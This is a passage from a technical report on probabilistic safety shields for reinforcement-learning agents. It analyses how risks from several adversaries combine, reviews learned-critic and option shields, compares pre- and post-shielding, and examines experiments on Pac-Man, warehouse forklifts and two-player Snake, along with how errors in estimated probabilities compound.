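With risks of 0.10 and 0.05, this gives 0.145. For more adversaries, the combined risk is one minus the product of the separate probabilities of staying safe. The calculation for four forklifts in the 200-place warehouse shrinks from one MDP with 1.6 trillion states to four with 80,000 each. If all the forklifts share one behaviour model, one table is enough for all of them.

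The formula is exact for independent events. Jansen and colleagues justify it by stating, without proof, that a crash with one adversary is stochastically independent of crashes with the others. The following test of this claim is original to this report.

Crashes with the two forklifts need not be independent even if the forklifts ignore each other, because the robot reacts to both. Swerving away from one forklift can take it into the path of the other. Each separate risk is also a minimum over all policies, and the policy that best avoids one forklift may not best avoid the other. The formula combines the two minimum risks as if the robot could follow both policies at once.

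It is possible to prove which way the error goes. Take two forklifts at y and z and a robot at x. Let S_k(x, y, z) be the highest probability with which the robot can avoid both for k rounds. Let A_k(x, y) and B_k(x, z) be the highest probabilities of avoiding each one alone. The claim is that

S_k(x, y, z) ≤ A_k(x, y) · B_k(x, z).

For k = 0, both sides are 0 if the robot has already collided with either forklift, and 1 otherwise. Now suppose the claim holds for k − 1 rounds, and the robot moves to x′. Each forklift's next move depends only on its own place and the robot's zone, so the two moves are independent once x′ is known. Let p(y′) and q(z′) be their probabilities. The probability of staying safe after moving to x′ is then

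Σ p(y′) · q(z′) · S_{k−1}(x′, y′, z′) ≤ [Σ p(y′) · A_{k−1}(x′, y′)] · [Σ q(z′) · B_{k−1}(x′, z′)].

Each bracket is the best probability of avoiding one forklift alone after this move, so the inequality holds for every single action. (If the robot drives onto an occupied place, both sides are zero.) When we maximize over the robot's move x′, the left side must use the same x′ for both forklifts, while A_k and B_k are maximized separately, so their product is at least as large as the left side. This proves the claim for k rounds, and the same argument works for any number of adversaries.

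The true risk is therefore at least the combined figure, 1 − A_k · B_k, so treating adversaries separately can understate the risk but not overstate it. The true risk equals the combined figure if a single policy is best against every adversary.

The gap between the combined risk and the true risk can be large. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to enter a passage where it can't stop or turn back. The passage has two exits, with a different forklift near each. Whichever exit the robot takes, the forklift there drives into it with probability 0.3. If only one forklift were present, the robot could leave without risk by the exit with no forklift. Each separate risk of entering is therefore 0, and so is the combined risk, but the true risk is 0.3.

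Once the robot is inside, the shield correctly assigns a risk of 0.3 to each exit, but by then the robot has no safer option. The mistake happens one decision earlier, when the robot can still choose between entering and waiting. If waiting outside had a risk of 0.05, the ratio rule would block waiting and force the robot into the passage. If each forklift were certain to block its exit, the combined risk of entering would still be 0, but the true risk would be 1.

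The ghosts in Pac-Man can also surround the player. Jansen and colleagues attribute the encirclements in their harder mazes to the ten-step horizon. But a shield that calculates the risk from each ghost separately could miss an encirclement even with a much longer horizon, because no single ghost can surround the player. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two causes.

The proof requires that adversaries don't react to each other. Suppose two forklifts always enter a crossing together, each from its own side, with probability 0.1 per round. The true risk of crossing is 0.1, but the formula gives 0.19, an overestimate. If the forklifts instead coordinate to enter at different times, each still with probability 0.1, the true risk is 0.2, slightly more than the formula gives, even for a robot that simply drives across.

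### Finding and reducing the error

The proof also suggests an upper bound. If the robot follows a fixed route for the next h rounds without reacting to the forklifts, crashes with different forklifts are independent in the model, and the formula is exact for that route. The lowest risk among all such routes is an upper bound on the true minimum, because a robot that reacts can do at least as well. With three possible moves per round and h = 10, there are at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes.

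In the passage, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 0.3. Engineers could compute the joint model only for states where the two bounds would lead the shield to different decisions, and use the faster formula everywhere else. How often the decisions differ would depend on the site, and a robot in heavy traffic would probably need the joint model often.

Bouton and colleagues mention decomposition methods, another way of combining separate calculations, for scaling to environments with several traffic participants. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) also uses a model checker to compute each action's probability of reaching the goal safely, and keeps the actions whose probability is above a threshold.

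A simple way to decompose the problem is to allow an action if it is acceptable against each adversary separately, but this ignores how the risks add up. With λ = 0.12, an action with a risk of 0.12 from each of three forklifts would be allowed, although the combined risk is 1 − 0.88³, or about 0.32. The rule also fails in the passage, because entering is acceptable against either forklift alone. Dividing λ by the number of adversaries would keep the combined risk within the limit in the first case, but the rule would still allow the agent to enter the passage.

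Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, consider agents that can observe only part of the state. They split a problem into submodels that share information about states and actions, and compute the submodels' shields in parallel. They report that this makes the computation more efficient and preserves the properties of the shield. In the passage, the calculation for the northern forklift lacks this kind of shared information and would have to include the 0.3 risk at the south exit.

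### Leaving out distant adversaries

If every agent moves along at most one edge per turn, the robot and an adversary can together cover at most 2h edges within a horizon of h rounds. An adversary more than 2h edges away (20 edges for h = 10) can't meet the robot in that time, so the model checker can leave it out without changing any risk.

When the shield treats adversaries separately and the robot can wait, the range is even smaller, because a forklift more than h + 1 edges away contributes zero risk. The action risk assumes the safest behaviour after the first move, and a robot that then stands still is safe from any forklift that needs more than h moves to reach it. A joint calculation still needs the full 2h, because the robot may have to flee from a nearby forklift towards a distant one.

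The number of adversaries that matter then depends on how crowded the area around the robot is. Suppose a ring-shaped route has 200 places and four forklifts, each equally likely to be anywhere. A range of 20 edges covers 41 places, so each forklift is within range with probability 0.205. At most one forklift is in range in about 81% of cases, so there are no separate forklift models to combine. All four are in range in only 0.2% of cases. Ignoring distant adversaries therefore also makes it easier to avoid the error from treating adversaries separately, because a joint model of the few nearby forklifts is often small enough to compute with.

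Real traffic isn't spread so evenly. Near the exit of the warehouse, where the vehicles converge, several forklifts will be in range at once.

The limit of 2h also depends on how fast the vehicles move in the model. If a forklift can cover two places per round, the limit has to rise to 3h. On a one-way road network, an engineer has to check whether the two vehicles can reach a common place within h moves each, because the shortest path from one to the other may be a poor guide to this.

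### Shielding only some decisions

Jansen and colleagues also compute shields only for the situations that seem critical. In their warehouse, they shielded the crossings closest to the exit and let the agent choose freely elsewhere. The share of successful episodes rose from 0.16 without a shield to 0.31 with two shielded crossings, 0.59 with four and 0.71 with eight. Shielding more crossings had very little further effect, so most of the avoidable danger in this layout seems to have been near the exit.

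However, the risks for the shielded crossings are too low, because the backward calculation assumes that the robot takes the safest action at every later decision, even where no shield forces it to. Suppose a shielded crossing leads to an unshielded one, where the safest action has a risk of 0.01 but the robot takes one with a risk of 0.20. The calculation for the shielded crossing still uses 0.01.

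Engineers could correct this by taking the highest risk instead of the lowest at every unshielded decision. The calculation would take no longer, and the result would hold whatever the agent did at those decisions. But using the highest risk might make every route look dangerous, in which case the engineers have left too many decisions unshielded.

The computation can always safely omit decisions made when no adversary is within range and the arena has no fixed hazards, because every action then has a risk of zero and the shield has nothing to block. Omitting any other decision safely requires knowledge of the site. For example, a crossing where accidents rarely happen can look harmless even though a wrong turn there commits the robot to a dangerous aisle.

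A remaining option is to compute the risks while the robot is operating, only for the decisions it is about to face.

### Learning the risk with ProSh

Könighofer and colleagues write that current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Some researchers therefore replace the model checker with a neural network that learns to estimate risk. This removes the need to list the states or have a behaviour model.

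*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) builds on the shield that carries a risk allowance in the state, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had developed for environments with known safety probabilities. Its method, ProSh, uses costs instead of accident probabilities. Each step may have a cost, a discount factor γ makes later costs count for less, and the agent has to keep its expected total cost within a budget. If an accident has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and nothing else has a cost, the expected total is the probability of an accident, except that later accidents count for less. With γ = 0.99, an accident after 100 steps counts as 0.37.

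A network called the backup critic, the counterpart of the action risk, learns from experience to estimate the lowest expected cost still achievable after each action. The agent proposes a probability and a cost allowance for each action. The shield raises any allowance that is below the critic's estimate, then checks whether the average allowance fits the remaining budget. If it doesn't, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, giving it just enough probability to bring the average within the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.12, the agent proposes a single action with an estimated cost of 0.20, and the safest action has an estimated cost of 0.04. Without discounting, the shield makes the agent take each action with probability 0.5, which brings the average to 0.12.

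The guarantee depends on the critic. If its estimate is never wrong by more than Δ, for any state and action, then the expected cost of a run is at most

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ).

This requires the starting budget to be at least roughly the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 adds 0.2 to the bound. To keep the addition below 0.01, the critic would have to be accurate to within 0.00005 everywhere, including in states that the agent has hardly visited. The paper cites conditions under which Δ shrinks towards zero, such as exact learning in a finite table with enough exploration, but that much exploration may include accidents. An operator also can't tell from these conditions how large Δ is on a given day.

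ProSh also loses a guarantee about reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that it can reach the best safe policy only where each action has only one possible outcome. In the two-aisle example from the impossibility proof, the model-based version lets the robot choose any allowances that average 0.5, such as 1 for the north aisle and 0 for the south. ProSh has no model of the possible next states, so the robot assigns an allowance only to its action. Each next state then receives its own minimum cost plus the same surplus, which gives 0.5 in both aisles. If racing is worth 10 in the north and 1 in the south, the best safe policy races only in the north and earns 5 on average. Under ProSh, the robot can race with probability 0.5 in each aisle, and earns 2.75 on average. The paper suggests that the agent might learn where risk is most worthwhile, but leaves this for future work.

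The ProSh experiments cover six simulated tasks, with three training runs each. On two tasks where robots walk or hop under a speed limit, ProSh stayed within the cost budget throughout training. On two tasks where a vehicle circles inside a boundary, it did so after a short initial phase. The two tasks that involve reaching a goal among hazards were harder. ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit on both, but the variation between runs extended above it in one task, and the paper doesn't count ProSh as fully safe in the other. Only one of the five competing methods was always safe on these two tasks, and it earned almost no reward. The results are encouraging for control problems that a model checker couldn't handle. They provide little evidence about forklifts, because the tasks test speed limits, boundaries and hazards rather than interactions with other agents that have their own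 habits.

### Learning the risk of longer manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a shield that looks only one step ahead, in which a short program of logical rules uses sensor readings to compute the probability that the next move is safe. The paper extends this shield to "options", which are manoeuvres of several steps, such as driving to the next intersection to the north. The safety of an option is the product of the safety probabilities of its steps, averaged over the ways the option might unfold.

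A critic learns this number without a model of the environment. After each step, it multiplies the probability that the step was safe by its current estimate for the rest of the option, and moves its old estimate towards this target. If the step was safe with probability 0.9 and the estimate for the rest is 0.8, the target is 0.72. If the option ends with this step, the target is 0.9.

The shield multiplies the probability that the agent gives each option by the option's safety, then rescales the results to add up to one, rather than blocking options. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.9 to an option with a safety of 0.1, and probability 0.1 to an option with a safety of 0.9. Both products are 0.09, so the agent takes each option half the time. The more strongly the agent prefers a dangerous option, the less effective the shield is. The shield has no parameter that corresponds to δ or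 λ.

Ascari and colleagues prove that option safety is well defined and that repeated calculation reaches it, provided each option ends within a fixed number of steps. The proof is for the exact calculation, which needs the true transition probabilities. It does not cover the learned critic or the accident probability of a whole run. The method also assumes that, once the path is known, the safety of each step is independent of the others. The experiments use correct rules and noise-free sensors.

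An option also acts as a horizon, because it can end just before an accident. In the dead-end aisle, the robot reaches the last place in round 12 and the forklift hits it in round 13. The manoeuvre "drive to the end of the aisle" would therefore finish without an accident, and even a perfect critic could rate it as safe.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town, on a grid of 43 by 43 cells and a smaller one where the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3. On the smaller map, training with a critic that learned online led to 75% fewer violations than training with the one-step shield, and a pretrained critic led to 98% fewer. On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield never learned to reach the goal. The agent using the new method with a pretrained critic reached it with almost no violations, and with an online critic it had 83% fewer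 violations than the safer of the two baselines that solved the task. Part of the advantage of pretraining arises because the comparison leaves out the experience the critic was pretrained on. In a real warehouse, collecting that experience could cause accidents before the main training begins.

The computation took little time. Training with an online neural critic took 156 to 193 seconds per 100,000 steps on a laptop, compared with 109 to 115 seconds for an unshielded agent choosing among the same options. But the critic's only inputs were the agent's coordinates and whether it was school time, which determines whether pedestrians are on the shortest route. To handle a moving forklift, the critic would also need the forklift's position, and probably much more data.

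Both methods replace a calculation that is exact for a given model with an estimate whose error is unknown. Where a behaviour model exists, engineers can measure that error on a small problem. A warehouse with 200 places and one forklift has only 80,000 states, so a model checker can compute every risk and engineers can compare the critic with the results. With γ = 0.99, a maximum error of 0.005 would add 1 to ProSh's bound, which would then place no limit on the probability of an accident. The error would probably be larger with four forklifts.

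## Running the shield with a learning agent

Whether the risks come from a model checker or a learned critic, software can apply them to a learning agent in two ways. It can offer the agent only the allowed actions, which Könighofer and colleagues call pre-shielding in their 2025 review, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any choice that the shield blocks, which they call post-shielding.

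### Before or after the choice

Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions (an action mask). Könighofer and colleagues note that some standard algorithms, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization, have versions that accept a mask, but that pre-shielding is hard to add to an algorithm without one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes a shield once, before training, and attaches it to an ordinary training script as a mask. Users don't have to write or inspect the model. In the paper's example with a moving adversary, the calculation assumes that the adversary does its best to catch the agent, so the calculated risks are at least as high as they would be if it used the adversary's learned habits.

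Post-shielding is easier to attach because the shield only has to intercept the action, but the designer must decide what replaces a blocked choice. Suppose a robot can turn left at a risk of 0.05, turn right at 0.08 or go straight at 0.20, and the agent expects the most reward from going straight and the least from turning left. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 0.10, so it blocks going straight. Under pre-shielding, the agent takes its best remaining option and turns right. Heck and colleagues replace a blocked choice with the safest action, so the robot would turn left and give up more reward than the shield's rule requires. If the learning algorithm ranks its actions, the shield can instead substitute the next-best allowed one, as Könighofer and colleagues suggest, and the robot turns right, as it does under pre-shielding.

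Another difference arises when the agent chooses at random, because Heck and colleagues apply the δ rule to the average risk of its mix of actions. Turning left with probability 0.9 and going straight with probability 0.1 has an average risk of 0.065, so the mix passes and the robot goes straight one time in ten. An action mask would always block going straight. To rule it out completely, a designer has to test the action the agent has drawn instead of the mix.

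For continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle, *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) compares masking, which lets the agent choose only from the allowed range, with replacing actions outside that range. In three environments where the allowed range depends on the state, masking seemed to work better as long as the allowed range was not too small a part of the full range.

Engineers can also wait until deployment to add a post-shield, as in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025). According to the paper, this can force the agent into safe but suboptimal behaviour. A robot that learned its route without a shield may plan to use a busy crossing, and the shield may stop it there every time. If it had trained with the shield, it could have learned that another aisle is quicker.

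### What the agent learns about blocked actions

Jansen and colleagues used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After each action, the algorithm moves this estimate part of the way towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

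The agent doesn't learn these estimates for actions that the shield blocks. At junction J with h = 9 and δ = 0.95, for example, the shield blocks waiting, so the robot always crosses. Suppose the robot loses 500 points for a collision and one point for each round, with no other rewards and no discounting. The estimate for crossing settles at −1 − 0.10 · 500 = −51, while the estimate for waiting stays at its starting value, say 0. If the algorithm took the maximum over both actions, it would value arriving at the junction at 0 and send the robot there too often. The algorithm must therefore take the maximum over the allowed actions only.

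With a post-shield, the agent would propose waiting, since 0 is more than −51, and the shield would make it cross. The designer then has to decide whether the result should update the estimate for waiting or the one for crossing. In a table with a separate entry for every state and action, updating the estimate for waiting does no harm while the shield stays the same, because proposing to wait at J leads to crossing. But most agents generalize from one state to another, so this agent would also lower its estimates for waiting at other crossings, including those where the shield allows it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the action the agent carried out, as do Könighofer and colleagues.

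Könighofer and colleagues add that a learning algorithm that converges in an MDP also converges with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This holds only while the shield's corrections stay fixed. Lowering δ when the agent makes no progress breaks this condition. So does relaxing the threshold as the agent becomes more proficient, which their review lists as an advantage of shielding. One remedy would be to add the current δ, and any counter that triggers its next change, to the state the agent observes.

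### A table or a calculation on the way

Jansen and colleagues compute the risks before training and store them in a table, where the shield can look them up almost instantly. In tests by Heck and colleagues, δ-shields handled at least 2,200 queries per second, including simulation time, and needed less than 14 MB of extra memory for a model with 87,000 states. Shields that keep extending their list of allowed choices during operation were slower, at 700 to 1,800 queries per second, and needed up to 432 MB.

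But a table has to cover every decision the agent might face, and it applies to only one floor plan. The largest Pac-Man shield took hours to compute, and if someone moved a shelf in a warehouse, at least part of the table would be out of date. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer and colleagues instead compute the risks during operation, and only for the next decision. A robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the far end, so the computer can work out the risks of that decision while the robot is on its way.

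As the robot sets off, the computer builds a small MDP that starts from everyone's current position. If the corridor takes six moves, only the adversaries make choices in the first six rounds. These rounds lead to a set of possible arrival states, all with the robot at the next crossing but the adversaries in different places. The MDP then continues for h more rounds, in which the robot also makes choices. Each state includes the round number, so no run can return to an earlier state, which makes the model quick to check. The model checker computes the action risk of each exit from the crossing, and the shield applies the δ rule and has its list ready when the robot arrives.

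The formal definition averages an exit's risk over all arrival states. Suppose a forklift is about to choose between north and south while the robot is still in the corridor. The table gives invented risks for the robot's two exits.

| Forklift's choice | Probability | Risk of turning left | Risk of turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| south | 0.7 | 0 | 0.20 |
| not yet known | | 0.12 | 0.14 |

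With δ = 0.9, the shield blocks turning right, because 0.9 · 0.14 = 0.126 is more than 0.12. If the forklift then goes north, the shield forces the robot to turn left at a risk of 0.40, although turning right would carry no risk.

Könighofer and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the shield when an adversary commits to a move. The new MDP starts from the observed state, so the forklift's choice is no longer random. The model's probabilities haven't changed, so most of the earlier computation can be reused. In the example, the recalculated shield allows only the risk-free exit, whichever way the forklift goes, and the accident probability falls from 0.12 to 0.

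The paper describes recalculation as an optimization for when enough time remains, but the example suggests that it also matters for safety. If the forklift commits just before the robot arrives, the shield can still look up the values for the state that has occurred, provided the program kept them from the first calculation.

In the later journal version, Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no guaranteed limit on computing time, so the robot may arrive before the result is ready. They therefore restrict the method to settings where the agent has an alternative, such as waiting. The alternative must also be safe, but a robot that waits for its shield at junction J has a 0.02 chance of a collision in every round. If the robot has to decide in every state, it also has almost no time to compute, and the small MDPs grow much faster.

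Timing tests on a two-player version of the computer game Snake ran 200 calculations for each setting. With horizons of up to 17, the slowest calculation took less than a second. At a horizon of 20, the average was below one second, but the slowest took about three. Near a horizon of 30, the average was more than ten seconds, and the slowest calculations took minutes. The true worst case may be slower than the slowest of 200, since a delay that occurs in 1.5% of calculations has about a 5% chance of not appearing in the sample. This version of Snake also has only one opponent, and each additional one multiplies the number of states.

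A table seems better where the layout is fixed and the robot must decide every second or so. Calculating on the way suits sites that change often and robots that go a long time between decisions.

### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested their precomputed shields during 300 episodes of Q-learning, with a horizon of ten steps. Pac-Man gains 10 points for each dot it eats and loses one point per step. The game ends when Pac-Man has eaten all the dots, which earns 500 extra points, or when a ghost catches it, which loses 500. The agent tried a random action 5% of the time.

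| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every game that Pac-Man doesn't win ends with a ghost catching it, so the accident rate is 100% minus the win rate. With one ghost, the shield reduced the accident rate from 96% to 16%. With three ghosts, the rate fell only from 99% to 93%. With four, it stayed at about 100%, but the shield delayed the accident, and Pac-Man earned about 840 points per game before a ghost caught it, instead of about 371.

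Jansen and colleagues blame the ten-step horizon for the losses with three and four ghosts, but computing the risk from each ghost separately is another possible cause. They could have tested this in the maze with two ghosts, where the shielded agent lost 60% of its games. That maze has at most 102 places, so a joint model of Pac-Man and both ghosts has at most 102³ · 3 states, or about 3.2 million. If an agent using a joint shield with the same horizon had lost far fewer games, the separate calculation would be the main cause.

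Other explanations are possible. The shield relaxed δ whenever the agent stopped making progress, and the paper doesn't report the starting value. The mazes also differ in both size and number of ghosts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adding a ghost.

In the warehouse, the agent controls one forklift among several. It earns 20 points for loading a package and 20 for delivering it, and loses one point per time step. It earns 500 points for delivering everything and loses 500 for a collision, and either event ends the episode. Jansen and colleagues varied how many of the crossings closest to the exit had a shield.

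| Shielded crossings | Average score | Win rate | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 | 84% |
| 2 | −28 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 | 29% |

The improvement is large, but collisions still occur in 29% of episodes, which no operator would accept. Jansen and colleagues don't give the lowest accident probability that any policy could achieve in this warehouse, so it's unclear how many of the remaining collisions a better shield could have prevented.

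The unshielded agents were also weak baselines. In Pac-Man, the agent's inputs were the distance to the closest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. In the warehouse, it could tell whether another vehicle was three steps away or one. The shield looked ten steps ahead, using a model of how the others move. The experiments therefore show that a short-sighted agent benefits greatly from a planner, but they provide little evidence about an agent that can see the whole maze. According to the paper's abstract, learning with a shield needs "orders of magnitude fewer episodes", but three hundred episodes are too few to find out how many an unshielded agent would need.

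### Two-player Snake

Könighofer and colleagues tested run-time shielding on a game in which two snakes compete to be the first to eat five apples. A snake that runs into its opponent loses. A previously trained agent controlled the opponent. The shield looked 15 steps ahead and allowed only the corridors with the lowest risk (δ = 1), so the learning agent could choose only when several corridors tied for the lowest risk.

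The shielded agent lost no training games through collisions, although it chose its actions at random 60% of the time. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with about 54% for an agent trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues tested each agent on 100 games, which gives 95% intervals of 90% to 99% and 44% to 64%, so chance in the test games can't explain the gap.

The comparison is less informative than it appears, because the learning agent's only input was the distance to the next apple. Without a shield, it could not detect the other snake, so it could not learn to avoid it. According to the journal version, the shield also stayed in place during the test games, so it is unclear whether the agent trained without a shield was tested with one.

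### Removing the shield after training

The journal version adds a fairer test with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network takes the map, both snakes and the apples as input. Könighofer and colleagues trained one agent without a shield and one with a shield that used an absolute bound of λ = 0.01. They trained two more with an "informed shield", which gives the agent a reward of −100 for every action it blocks. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. The table shows the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks by cutting off its opponent.

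| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 870 | 913 |
| shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

An agent that trained with a shield performs much worse without it. In the junction example, the robot that always had to cross learned a value of −51 for crossing and still has its initial estimate of 0 for waiting. Without the shield, it will choose to wait, and if it has stopped learning, it will keep waiting as long as the forklift stays at Y. Its accident probability then rises from 0.10 to 0.167.

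An informed shield is meant to fill this gap. In Snake it helped, but agents trained with it still won fewer games than the one trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. It applies to an action that might lead to a collision later, whereas an unshielded agent also experiences the moves immediately before the crash.

With the shield on, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 games, and the differences could easily be due to chance. They lost only when the opponent finished its apples first, never through a collision. In this game, adding a shield only at deployment therefore had no noticeable disadvantage. For the agent trained without a shield, adding one raised wins from 870 to 913. This gain of about four percentage points is probably a better guide to what a shield adds to a capable agent than the 42 points in the earlier experiment,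 although the map and rewards were different.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes removing the shield gradually by applying it with a probability that shrinks over time. The agent then increasingly experiences the penalties for actions the shield would have blocked. This method is intended for overly conservative shields, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous. In a real warehouse, the robot would learn through collisions, so the procedure should be run in a simulator. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent also needs its shield during operation, however it was trained.

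### Predicted risks and observed accidents

None of these experiments tests whether the predicted risks were accurate. Jansen and colleagues report scores and win rates, but they don't compare the risks in their table with how often the ghosts caught Pac-Man within the next ten steps. The deep Q-learning games had no collisions, which is consistent with a bound of 0.01 per decision but would also be consistent with a model that greatly overestimates the danger.

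A demonstration in the 2025 review comes closer. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to fly past buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. Their shields limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer accidents during training, but the review doesn't compare the accident rates with the limits. They also computed the shields from the same wind probabilities that the simulation used, and the simulation had no other agent whose behaviour the model could get wrong.

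A learning agent can have more accidents than the stored risks predict, even if the model is perfect, because each stored risk assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after its choice. A fair test of these risks would let the agent make one choice and then take only the safest actions until the horizon ends. If the predicted risk is 0.05, a thousand such trials should produce 50 collisions, give or take 14. The test would take little compute in a simulator, and with several ghosts it would also show how much risk the separate calculation misses.

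### Drawbacks and newer evidence

The 2025 review lists computational effort and dependence on a model as drawbacks of shielding. A shield can keep the agent out of states that the model marks as collisions, but it can't ensure that a camera system recognizes a forklift.

Shielding can also make learning worse. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and that a strict shield may prevent it from finding the best policy. In their drone demonstration, the shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take a long detour around the buildings, which lowered its final reward. With risk limits of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone learned faster and got a higher reward than it did with no shield or with the strictest one. The trade-off is harder in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, because the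 shield learns from the agent's own experience. If the shield blocks a harmless action, the agent can't collect the data that would show it is harmless, so the agent sometimes has to try actions the shield would block.

In tests by Heck and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the agent. The table compares their reward-driven agent with the careful one, which had trained with modified rewards. It gives each agent's accident probability without a shield and the share of its choices that the classical shield allowed.

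| Model | Accidents, reward-driven agent | Accidents, careful agent | Choices allowed, reward-driven agent | Choices allowed, careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2% | 2% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0.063 | 77% | 98% |
| Drone, small map | 0.240 | 0.014 | 21% | 55% |
| Drone, large map | 0.912 | 0.016 | 16% | 99% |

On the large drone map, the modified rewards alone reduced the accident probability from 0.912 to 0.016, and even the strictest shield then had almost nothing to block. The modified rewards made no difference in the corridor. Penalizing risky choices in the reward is therefore worth trying even for an agent that will always have a shield, since it can reduce the number of choices the shield has to block.

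## Allowing for error in the estimated probabilities

A model checker computes risks that are exact only for the model it is given, and the probabilities in the behaviour model are estimates. Errors in these estimates add up over rounds and adversaries, so the computed risks can be much less accurate than the estimated probabilities.

### How the error grows with the horizon

A common measure of the gap between a true distribution P and an estimate P̂ is the total variation,

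TV(P, P̂) = ½ Σ |P(v) − P̂(v)|,

where the sum runs over all possible moves v. It equals the largest amount by which P and P̂ can disagree about the probability of any set of moves. If the forklift's true probabilities are 0.13 for X, 0.03 for J and 0.84 for staying, and the model has 0.10, 0.02 and 0.88, the total variation is ½ · (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.04.

Suppose every estimated distribution is within ε of the true one. Let e_k be the largest error, over all states, in the lowest achievable risk for the next k transitions. With no transitions left, e_0 = 0. On the robot's turn, each action leads to a known next state, whose estimated risk is off by at most e_{k−1}. The smallest of these risks is then also off by at most e_{k−1}, so the error doesn't grow.

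On an adversary's turn, the calculation averages slightly wrong values using slightly wrong probabilities. The wrong values contribute at most e_{k−1}. The wrong probabilities contribute at most ε, because all values lie between 0 and 1, and shifting a probability of ε from one place to another changes their average by at most ε. Therefore e_k ≤ e_{k−1} + ε. In h rounds, m adversaries make h · m moves, so the computed risk is off by at most

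h · m · ε.

With ten rounds (h = 10), four adversaries (m = 4) and ε = 0.01, the bound hmε on the error in the computed risk is 0.4. If the computed risk is 0.05, this bound allows a true risk of up to 0.45. A slightly tighter bound is 1 − (1 − ε)^(hm), which gives 0.33. The error can reach this tighter bound. If each of four forklifts hits the robot with probability 0.01 per round whatever the robot does, and the model gives these moves a probability of zero, the computed risk is 0 and the true risk over ten rounds is 0.33. For most decisions the error is much smaller. For example, the risk of crossing at the junction depends on a single move by the forklift, so the computed risk is off by at most ε at any horizon.

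By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a distribution over three moves to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 24,000 observations. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 in the ten-round risk with four adversaries, ε would have to be 0.00025, which takes about 38 million observations for each combination of place and zone. Halving the horizon allows twice the ε and so requires a quarter of the data. Shorter horizons also reduce computing time, but they miss accidents that happen later.

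*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures the error of its learned models as total variation averaged over all states and actions. This average fell mainly at the first update, after 1,000 episodes, and changed little afterwards, although the estimates for the transitions that the agent used most kept improving. Such an average can't replace ε in the bound, because it can be small even if the model is badly wrong about one dangerous move.

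### Planning for the worst case

Engineers can also include the uncertainty in the calculation itself. A robust MDP has a set of possible distributions for each state and action instead of a single one. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an opponent, "nature", chooses the probabilities that are worst for the agent. The recursion for the risk gains one extra step:

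R_k(s, a) = max Σ P(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′), V_k(s) = min R_k(s, a).

The maximum runs over all distributions P in the set for s and a, and the minimum over the available actions.

If the set consists of intervals, a short procedure finds the worst distribution. It gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits. Suppose the forklift moves to X with a probability in [0.05, 0.15] and to J with a probability in [0.01, 0.04], so it stays at Y with a probability between 0.81 and 0.94. For a robot that waits once and then crosses, J means a collision, Y means a further risk of 0.15, and X means the way is clear. The lower limits add up to 0.87. Of the remaining 0.13, J receives 0.03 and Y receives 0.10. The worst distribution is 0.04 for J, 0.91 for Y and 0.05 for X, with a risk of 0.04 + 0.91 · 0.15 = 0.1765.

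| Robot's policy | Risk from point estimates | Worst-case risk | Worst-case probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosses at once | 0.10 | 0.15 | X 0.15 |
| waits once, then crosses | 0.108 | 0.1765 | X 0.05 and J 0.04, then X 0.15 |
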